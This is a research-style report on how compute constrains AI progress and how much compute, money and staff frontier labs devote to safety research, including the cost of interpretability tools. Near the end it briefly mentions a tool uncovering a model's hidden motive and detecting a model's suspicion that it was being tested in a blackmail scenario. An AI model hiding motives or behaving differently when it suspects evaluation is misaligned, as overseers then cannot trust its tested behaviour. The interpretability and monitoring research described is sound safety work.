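A company behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to confirm it.

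### The elasticity of research pace to compute

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to a constant power, that power is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving a lab's research compute multiplies its pace by 0.5^0.5, or about 0.71, so a year's progress would take about 17 months.

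The table gives the remaining pace for three illustrative elasticities.

| Research compute left | Elasticity of 1/3 | Elasticity of 1/2 | Elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 79% | 71% | 50% |
| 25% | 63% | 50% | 25% |

Small cuts cost little unless the elasticity is close to one, which matters for any proposal to cap research compute.

The lowest value in the table is close to an estimate for OpenAI by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, published by Epoch AI in 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses that estimate in an appendix. The estimate gives human labour a weight of about 0.67 and experimental compute the remaining 0.33. The elasticity would then be about one third, or lower if researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. But this treats labour as something a lab keeps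 when it loses chips, which is true of human staff but not of AI agents.

### Can AI researchers make up for missing compute?

Some people argue that good researchers can partly make up for a shortage of compute because they waste fewer experiments. They choose better ideas, design tests more carefully and use small models to predict what would happen in large ones. On this view, a lab with a huge supply of AI researchers could make rapid progress on a fixed number of chips. Sceptics reply that labs eventually have to test ideas at close to full scale, however good their researchers are.

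Economists express this disagreement through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. σ is different from the elasticity of research pace. With compute fixed, extra labour can keep raising output if σ is above one, but if σ is below one, output approaches a limit that only more compute can raise.

The next table is an illustration that uses a standard formula with equal weights on labour and experimental compute.

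| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour and the same compute | Effort left after halving compute, at today's labour | Effort left after halving compute, once labour has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 times | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 30 times | 73% | 95% |

At today's level of labour, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) hardly changes how much research effort falls when a lab loses half its compute, but it matters greatly once labour is abundant. If σ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers only doubles research effort, and effort then becomes almost proportional to compute. If σ is 2, losing half the compute after the same increase would hardly reduce research effort.

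That last result assumes that the lab keeps all its researchers. If the researchers are AI models running on the same chips as the experiments, halving the number of chips halves both, so research effort halves whatever the value of σ. Replacing people with AI can therefore make a lab's pace more sensitive to its total compute, even if AI labour is an excellent substitute for experiments. Better software can offset some of the loss by letting the same chips run more AI researchers.

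### What the data on substitution show

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can replace labour, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee.

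The first version of the analysis gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. The second version accounts for experiments near the frontier needing more compute as training runs grow, so a company can have far more chips and still be unable to run more of these experiments. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and σ is –0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

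Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the answer. They report that their robustness checks gave similar results, but one check, which calculates the price of compute differently, lowers the first estimate to 0.89. That is just below one, so the inputs would no longer count as substitutes.

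The second version has a more basic problem. The companies did not disclose their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant, although it is one of the two inputs they want to study. It also builds training compute into the outcome they are trying to explain, so the close fit to the data is weak evidence for the model.

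A third also looks far too low. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for other research in 2024 as for its final runs. A constant error in this ratio would not change σ, but σ could change a lot if the ratio shifted over the decade.

Others were already debating the question. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, wrote a 2025 essay on compute bottlenecks that Whitfill and Wu recommend as a summary of the arguments. The title of Ho and Whitfill's later essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, seems right, because records of what labs bought can't separate the effect of compute from everything else that changed at the same time. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials. A lab could do this more easily than anyone else, by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and comparing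 what they achieve.

More recently, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour only if each extra point of capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They roughly estimate that each point has raised research productivity by 9% since the launch of coding agents, though they think the figure has been rising.

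On that estimate, AI progress in September 2026 still needed growing inputs to keep accelerating. But the gap between 9% and 15% is small for such an uncertain calculation, and a few more productive generations of models could close it. A model published the next month, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), examines how AI replaces human research labour but leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the process.

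### What slower compute growth would do to capability dates

Whitfill and colleagues forecast how a compute shortage would affect the time horizon, a measure developed by the nonprofit evaluator METR. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate.

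The forecast makes two main assumptions. The first is that the time horizon grows as a power of effective training compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The second is that those methods improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute, with no separate role for researchers. Under these assumptions, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

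If a lab's compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale would fall by about a third. The horizon would then double every 10 or 11 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues' main forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, growth continues at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows.

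| Milestone | If past growth continues | With the projected slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 2029 | 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | — | 7 years later than on the past trend |

The delay is longer for the 80% milestone because AI models reach it later, so more of the remaining progress happens during the slow years. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Halving the growth rate of compute would then reduce the growth rate of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

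Diminishing returns to training compute would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for them, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success increased from two years to seven. They found weak signs of diminishing returns in two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used the same methods but different amounts of compute. The time horizon still rose fairly steadily with compute over about four orders of magnitude.

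The largest doubt concerns the role of research labour. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast assumes that AI researchers can't speed up progress without more chips, which they accept is contestable. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, companies can't compensate this way, because better algorithms also require more experimental compute.

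The slowdown may also come later than assumed in the forecast, because OpenAI leased its 10-gigawatt campus after making those projections. Compute grows quickly until 2028 in both scenarios, so rapid progress in 2026 doesn't contradict the forecast.

A temporary shortage slows AI progress much less than permanently slower compute growth does. If a lab's compute quadruples every year and it suddenly loses half, it will regain its old level in six months. Under the forecast's assumptions, the lab would end up about six months behind schedule and then progress at its previous rate.

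### The fast gains of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released evidence that its models had begun improving much faster at pretraining, the most basic stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's measurements of pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki accepted that publishing the figures would help competitors, but he wanted labs to have a shared measure for pacing.

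To calculate the loss, researchers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. They then average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

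GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these scores, the models typically assign the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Small differences in score can therefore accompany very large differences in what a model can do.

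Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

Steady growth in compute would not normally produce such a sharp change, because under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. OpenAI must have increased its training compute unusually quickly, found better methods or data, or started using improvements it already had. The way the change was measured may also explain part of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the test set is small and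 that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The published chart plots loss against time, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. If the newest models reached a lower loss with the same number of operations as older ones, the gain would have come from better methods or data. Even then, the chart wouldn't show how many experiments OpenAI needed to find those improvements.

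One plausible explanation for the bend in the curve gives compute a large role. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that fixing the problem let it apply two years of accumulated research and use computing power that had been available all along. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. The model's timing matches the bend.

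The earlier scores fit this account. Mowshowitz observes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled in 2025, so the company had far more compute for larger runs when the loss began to fall steeply. If gw is right, much of the 2026 improvement was a one-time catch-up, and the loss won't keep falling as fast.

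Pachocki expects more advances and thinks a similar burst in pretraining methods is conceivable as soon as 2027. That would be a much better test of whether better methods can substitute for more compute, especially if OpenAI's compute grew more slowly that year.

### How much better methods can save

Other measurements confirm that better methods save a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a rate of about 3.5-fold a year based on time horizons, with a very wide margin of error. At either rate, a lab with a fixed number of chips could train a much better model each year if it could keep finding improvements without more compute for experiments.

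Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, looked at where such savings came from. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training techniques reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44.

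Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about one ten-millionth as many as a recent frontier run. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text. They also think their figure undervalues research on model design, because its main benefit was to make larger runs possible. Without it, training on many thousands of chips tends to become unstable or run out of memory. Such improvements are most useful to a lab that has the extra chips.

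Data research may be easier to do with little compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited by Patel and Han, noted that many past improvements in data were of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. They could train models on different selections of text and see which performed best. If tests on small models give reliable results, a lab could run many of them with the compute needed for one large run.

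### Progress that pretraining loss misses

Pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning (RL), which has driven much of the recent progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had similar pretraining losses, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from RL. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and warned that it also leaves out RL.

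Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models appeared. Labs began using more reinforcement learning then and let models use more compute for each answer. The fourth measure showed no acceleration; it came from a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

Loss fell steeply in 2026, but the broader capability indices don't show an equally clear break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on December 5 that this is because models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to treat a sevenfold acceleration in the fall in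 loss as a sevenfold acceleration in AI progress.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how fast AI would progress if pretraining stopped improving. He compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval from 35 to 75%. If that also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a shortage that only prevented larger or better pretraining would slow progress by about half. A general shortage of compute would probably slow it more, because RL and long reasoning also need compute.

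## How much of a lab's compute, money and staff goes to safety research?

Anthropic estimates that safety research took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Evidence about the other leading labs is mostly indirect. It includes a pledge that OpenAI made in 2023, former employees' accounts, and counts of published papers.

### Anthropic's estimate

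Anthropic released the figure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading labs to slow down together. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company chose to track compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research. Anthropic also explained its methods so that other labs could take the same measurements.

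The estimate covers July 13 to 20. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic considers it conservative because it excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable. It also excludes the compute that runs safety classifiers. Anthropic also says that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the estimate doesn't show that safety is only 6% of its research effort.

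The labels behind the figure are rough. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic made a best effort to label one week's work. The company normally plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it had no long-term records of safety compute to check the labels against. One week is also a short sample, so a single large experiment could noticeably change the share.

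Two news reports give the same 6% but disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the research that AI systems carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research, whether or not it concerned safety. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of Anthropic's automated research is twice its share of the company's research overall, perhaps because safety work is easier to hand to agents.

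Comparisons between labs would need a common method and independent checks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Google and Meta have not disclosed how much compute their AI labs have in total, so even a published percentage would be hard to convert into a number of chips. According to Gan, the six AI and chip companies that joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

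### How much of Anthropic's total compute is that?

Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research and development compute. Safety's share of the company's total compute must be lower, because Anthropic also uses chips to serve customers.

Gan used the accounts in Anthropic's share filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), to estimate the largest share of its compute spending that could have gone to serving paying customers. That upper limit was 38% in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026, so at least 62% and 73% went to everything else. If the reported first-quarter figure is right, Anthropic spent about $8.6 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which at most $2.3 billion served paying customers and at least $6.3 billion went elsewhere.

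The 73% of Anthropic's compute spending that doesn't go to serving paying customers includes capability research, model development, safety research, internal use of its own models, and serving free Claude users. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share spent on safety research, or even on research as a whole. A lab that did no safety research could have the same figure.

The share that went to research and development could therefore be well below 73%. Gan cites an estimate of about 60% for Anthropic in 2025. The table illustrates what the 6% would mean under different assumptions. It uses the illustrative fleet of 2.4 million H100-equivalents based on Anthropic's third-quarter spending, and the annual rate of nearly $40 billion that You calculates from the same quarter.

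| Research and development, as a share of all compute (assumed) | Safety share of all compute | Safety compute, in H100-equivalents | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% | 72,000 | $1.2 billion |
| 60% | 3.6% | 86,000 | $1.4 billion |
| 73% | 4.4% | 105,000 | $1.7 billion |

Safety research probably took between 3 and 4.4% of Anthropic's compute that week, if the company's labels are right. At 4.4%, Anthropic's safety researchers would have had about as much computing power as all of OpenAI had at the end of 2023. The dollar figures cover only compute, not researchers' pay.

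In the filing, Anthropic tells investors that its compute is "a single, fungible pool" divided among research, model development, customers and internal use. It doesn't list safety research as a separate use. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, but that duty doesn't require any particular amount of safety research.

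A filing written for investors may also not give a full account of safety spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic is downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business. If so, the filing is weak evidence about how much Anthropic prioritizes safety.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

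The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic to continue his research.

TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had often refused the team's requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%, according to several people who knew its work. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not publish figures that could confirm or refute their account. But Leike had publicly complained about compute, which makes the reports much more credible.

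A group of US senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it would honour the pledge. Sam Altman wrote on X in August 2024 that the company was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI told the senators that it had never intended the pledge to apply only to a single team.

Altman's reply changed the pledge in two ways. The 2023 announcement was about aligning superintelligence, but "safety efforts" could also include misuse filters on products. He also left out the words "secured to date", so his version could mean 20% of a total that was growing very quickly.

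The original wording was ambiguous because "secured" could mean only chips that were running in July 2023, or also capacity that Microsoft had agreed to provide later. OpenAI also didn't say whether it would set aside a fifth of those chips for all four years or spread a smaller total over the period. The table applies several readings to Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's fleet. It uses the end-of-2023 fleet because no estimate exists for July, when the fleet was presumably smaller.

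| Reading of the pledge (illustrative) | H100-equivalents | Share of the fleet at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of one year's computing by the end-2023 fleet, spread over four years | 5,000 on average | 0.3% |
| 20% of the end-2023 fleet, for all four years | 21,000 | 1.2% |
| 20% of the end-2024 fleet, if "secured" included a further year's additions | 77,000 | 4.4% |
| 20% of the whole fleet as it grows | 349,000 by the end of 2025 | 20% |

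The largest figure is almost 70 times the smallest. The most natural reading of the 2023 text is probably 21,000 H100-equivalents throughout all four years. That would have been a fifth of OpenAI's compute in late 2023, and other teams would have had to give up a lot. The same amount was about 5% of the fleet by the end of 2024 and 1.2% a year later.

A promise of a fixed amount of compute therefore takes up a much smaller share of a lab's total as the lab grows. Over four years, 21,000 H100-equivalents would do about as much computing as OpenAI's end-2025 fleet could do in 17 days. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still provide the full amount with a small share of its compute. That would not make up for the experiments the Superalignment team couldn't run in 2023 and 2024, when compute was scarce and the team still existed.

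Percentages from different years can mislead. On the illustrative figures above, Anthropic's safety researchers used 3.5 to 5 times as much compute in July 2026 as OpenAI's pledge would have set aside under this reading, even though Anthropic's figure is a much smaller percentage of its total compute.

### How many people work on safety?

Public staff counts are rare, and the best-known one for OpenAI is a former employee's estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had once worked on the safety of future, more capable systems, and that he thought only about 16 were left. His estimate excludes staff who worked on the safety of existing products, and some of the people he no longer counted may have changed teams but kept doing some safety work. A smaller team can still have as much compute as before, although Leike's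 account suggests that his team was short of it.

Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of research effort as AI systems do more of the work. By Anthropic's own measure, its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude itself rated how far AI had taken over each task, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate. Still, a safety team of 20 people with thousands of AI agents may do more than a team of 100 without them, a difference that would show up in compute use but not in headcount.

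### Counting labs' publications

Publications are easier to count than staff or chips. In January 2026, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index for *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026). The OpenAI posts went back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, but the Google DeepMind index started in 2023. Finke left out other companies, mainly because they had no similar collection.

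Finke used a Gemini model to estimate, from each publication's title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a publication as safety research if the safety probability rounded up to one. He then fitted a curve for each company to see how its share of safety research had changed over time.

The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that someone who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equally. However, the 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the data can't support a firm ranking.

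Readers of the version Finke posted on LessWrong found more serious problems. The count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts because the company publishes them on a separate alignment blog. Google DeepMind also does a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, and because it can publish this work freely, its apparent safety share is lower.

The most damaging objection is that labs rarely publish research that makes frontier models more capable, because competitors could copy it. Publishing safety work hurts a lab much less. Finke had expected labs to publish successful capability research after about six months, but a commenter replied that they never publish most of it.

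Suppose, for example, that a lab completes 100 projects in a year, 10 of them about safety. If it publishes eight of the safety projects and nine of the others, safety makes up 47% of its publications. If the lab does the same mix of research the next year and again publishes eight safety projects, but publishes 27 of the others to promote its products, that share falls to 23%.

Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where Finke suggests that the teams behind products such as Claude Code may simply have become more vocal. He also found that the two companies' blog posts are not directly comparable, since OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posting than Anthropic does.

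Publication counts might still show a large change in one lab's behaviour, such as a safety team that stops publishing. But they are a poor basis for comparing labs, and they can't provide even a rough estimate of safety compute, because a paper on alignment theory might need no chips while a single experiment on a frontier model could need thousands.

### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

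In the wider field, three of the most important machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026. A language model that read every title and abstract classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety research.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
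| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share grew about 25-fold in seven years and rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the organisations and funders that specialise in safety. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 were connected to one of these organisations or funders, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available.

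The leading labs contributed to at most 232 of the safety papers from all eight years, or 10% of the total. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51, and some papers may be counted for more than one lab. Labs publish much of their safety research as blog posts or reports, so their true contribution is larger.

Safety's share of the field can rise without labs giving safety a larger share of their chips. University researchers have far less compute than a frontier lab, and the conferences don't cover unpublished capability research. The growth suggests that many more people now have the skills to do safety research, so a shortage of researchers should be a weaker reason for labs to keep their safety research small.

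### Outside safety indexes

Finke recommends the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, as a much better version of his own count. An expert panel grades companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very capable AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies received grades in the D range.

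The index covers much more than publications, and it includes companies that Finke had to leave out. But it grades policies and practices, so it can't replace disclosure of the share of resources a lab gives to safety. A company could improve its grade by publishing a better safety framework without giving its safety researchers more chips. Its grade could also stay the same if it doubled its safety compute in secret.

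### What counts as safety research?

All these figures depend on where one draws the line between safety and capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to align models with what people want, and it became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. Safety teams can likewise test a model's hacking skills to judge whether it is dangerous, and capability teams can use the same test to judge whether it has improved.

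Safeguards are also hard to classify. In August 2026, Anthropic used a real-time monitor to check more than a billion decisions by its AI agents, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Developing such a monitor is safety research and running it is a safeguard, but the same team might do both on the same chips.

The purpose of a definition affects which errors are acceptable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that regulators could use to limit capability research. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify work by its real effect, so they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let a lab avoid the limit by renaming its projects. This approach leads to a low safety share, as does Anthropic's decision to leave work that serves both safety and capabilities out of its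 6%.

A lab that has promised a minimum safety share has the opposite incentive, to count more of its work as safety. OpenAI has disclosed that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. If a lab counted safeguards on that scale as "safety efforts", it could meet most of a 20% pledge without doing any alignment research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal for audited disclosures, describes an illustrative lab that can be used to compare the definitions. The lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers. The table treats all of the other research as safety research. It makes up about 6% of the lab's research compute, which is close to Anthropic's estimate.

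| What the lab counts as safety | Safety share of all compute (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Only research outside capability research | 4% |
| The same, plus safeguards | 8% |
| The same, plus a tenth of capability research that also improves safety | 14% |
| The same, but with a fifth of capability research instead of a tenth | 21% |

The lab could thus report any share from 4% to 21% without changing how it uses its compute. The choice of definition also affects counts of papers, but less. Excluding the 199 papers on safeguards and the 298 on adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) lowers safety's share of conference papers from 2019 to 2026 from 4.2% to 3.3%. Adding papers on fairness or on hallucinations, which the classification put in separate groups, would raise the share.

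## Which kinds of safety work need a lot of compute?

Most safety experiments with published figures used little compute. Researchers at Anthropic used 576 chip-hours for the main stage of training a tool that translates the internal activity of a model into text. The model had 27 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A frontier training run of 56 million chip-hours would take about 100,000 times as much compute as that stage. Experiments need more compute when researchers repeat them many times, move them to a much larger model, or have to watch AI agents work for days. Labs rarely publish how much compute they use for safety experiments on their own frontier models, so the published figures probably leave out the most compute-intensive work.

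### Interpretability

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network used to break activations into parts people can recognise. It converts an activation into a much longer list, then uses that list to approximate the original activation. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation while keeping nearly every entry in the longer list at zero. If this works, each entry, called a feature, stands for something a person can name, such as chocolate in a recipe.

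Training a sparse autoencoder requires compute to run the model over a large amount of text and collect its activations, and then to train the autoencoder on them. A small autoencoder took less than an hour to train on one Nvidia A40 chip, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). But the study found a smooth trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features, with no obvious best setting, so researchers tend to train many versions, often for several layers.

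*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) shows what such a comparison costs. The study trained 30 autoencoders, with different designs and sparsity settings, on each of three open-weight models. Each autoencoder learned from about 500 million tokens. The table's chip-hours assume that both of the study's A800 chips were busy throughout, and its dollar figures assume $2 per chip-hour.

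| Model | Parameters | Autoencoders | Hours on two chips | Chip-hours | Cost (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 30 | 17 | 34 | $68 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3 billion | 30 | 37 | 74 | $148 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 30 | 60 | 120 | $240 |

All 90 autoencoders took 228 chip-hours, or about $460. The larger Gemma model is 4.5 times the size of the smaller one, and its autoencoders took 3.5 times as many chip-hours. If that pattern continued, 30 autoencoders for a model ten times as large as Gemma-2-2B would take about 230 chip-hours, or 340 if chip-hours grew in proportion to size. Size is only a rough guide, because the Qwen model's autoencoders took more than twice as long as those for the slightly smaller Gemma model.

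A different tool provides a direct measurement of how compute grows with model size. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Training took 10 hours on an H100 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on an H200, which is an H100 with more memory, for a 70-billion-parameter one. Chip-hours therefore grew almost exactly in proportion to size, rising ninefold for 8.75 times as many parameters, with the same method and amount of data.

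Training sparse autoencoders for a frontier model could take more compute than this rule suggests. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an OpenAI study, hypothesised that a model as broadly capable as GPT-4 would need a very large number of features. An autoencoder's size is proportional to the length of the activation times the number of features. Suppose a model ten times larger has activations two to three times as long and needs ten times as many features. Training its autoencoder on the same amount of text would then take 20 to 30 times as much compute.

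Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that the high cost of training a full set of autoencoders limited research outside industry. Their team at Google DeepMind trained and released autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma 2 models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used autoencoders from this release instead of training new ones, but the study still took 250 chip-hours on A40s. About 240 of those hours went to changing groups of features and seeing how the model's output changed.

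### Turning internal activity into text

The tool that took 576 chip-hours is a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It starts as two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

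For Google's Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about $1,150 at $2 per chip-hour. That is more than six times the chip-hours of the activation oracle, for a model less than half the size. The reconstructions captured 38% of the variation in the activations at the start and 71% at the end. The share rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles, so each further gain of the same size takes more compute than the last.

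A lab may also need several of these tools for one model. In one test, a natural language autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's middle revealed a hidden motive, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not.

Using the tool also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. When they looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, they read only 50 tokens from each response. In a blackmail scenario, they found less suspicion this way than the model had openly stated, apparently because the sample mostly missed the short passage where the model stated it.

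### Alignment training and its comparison runs

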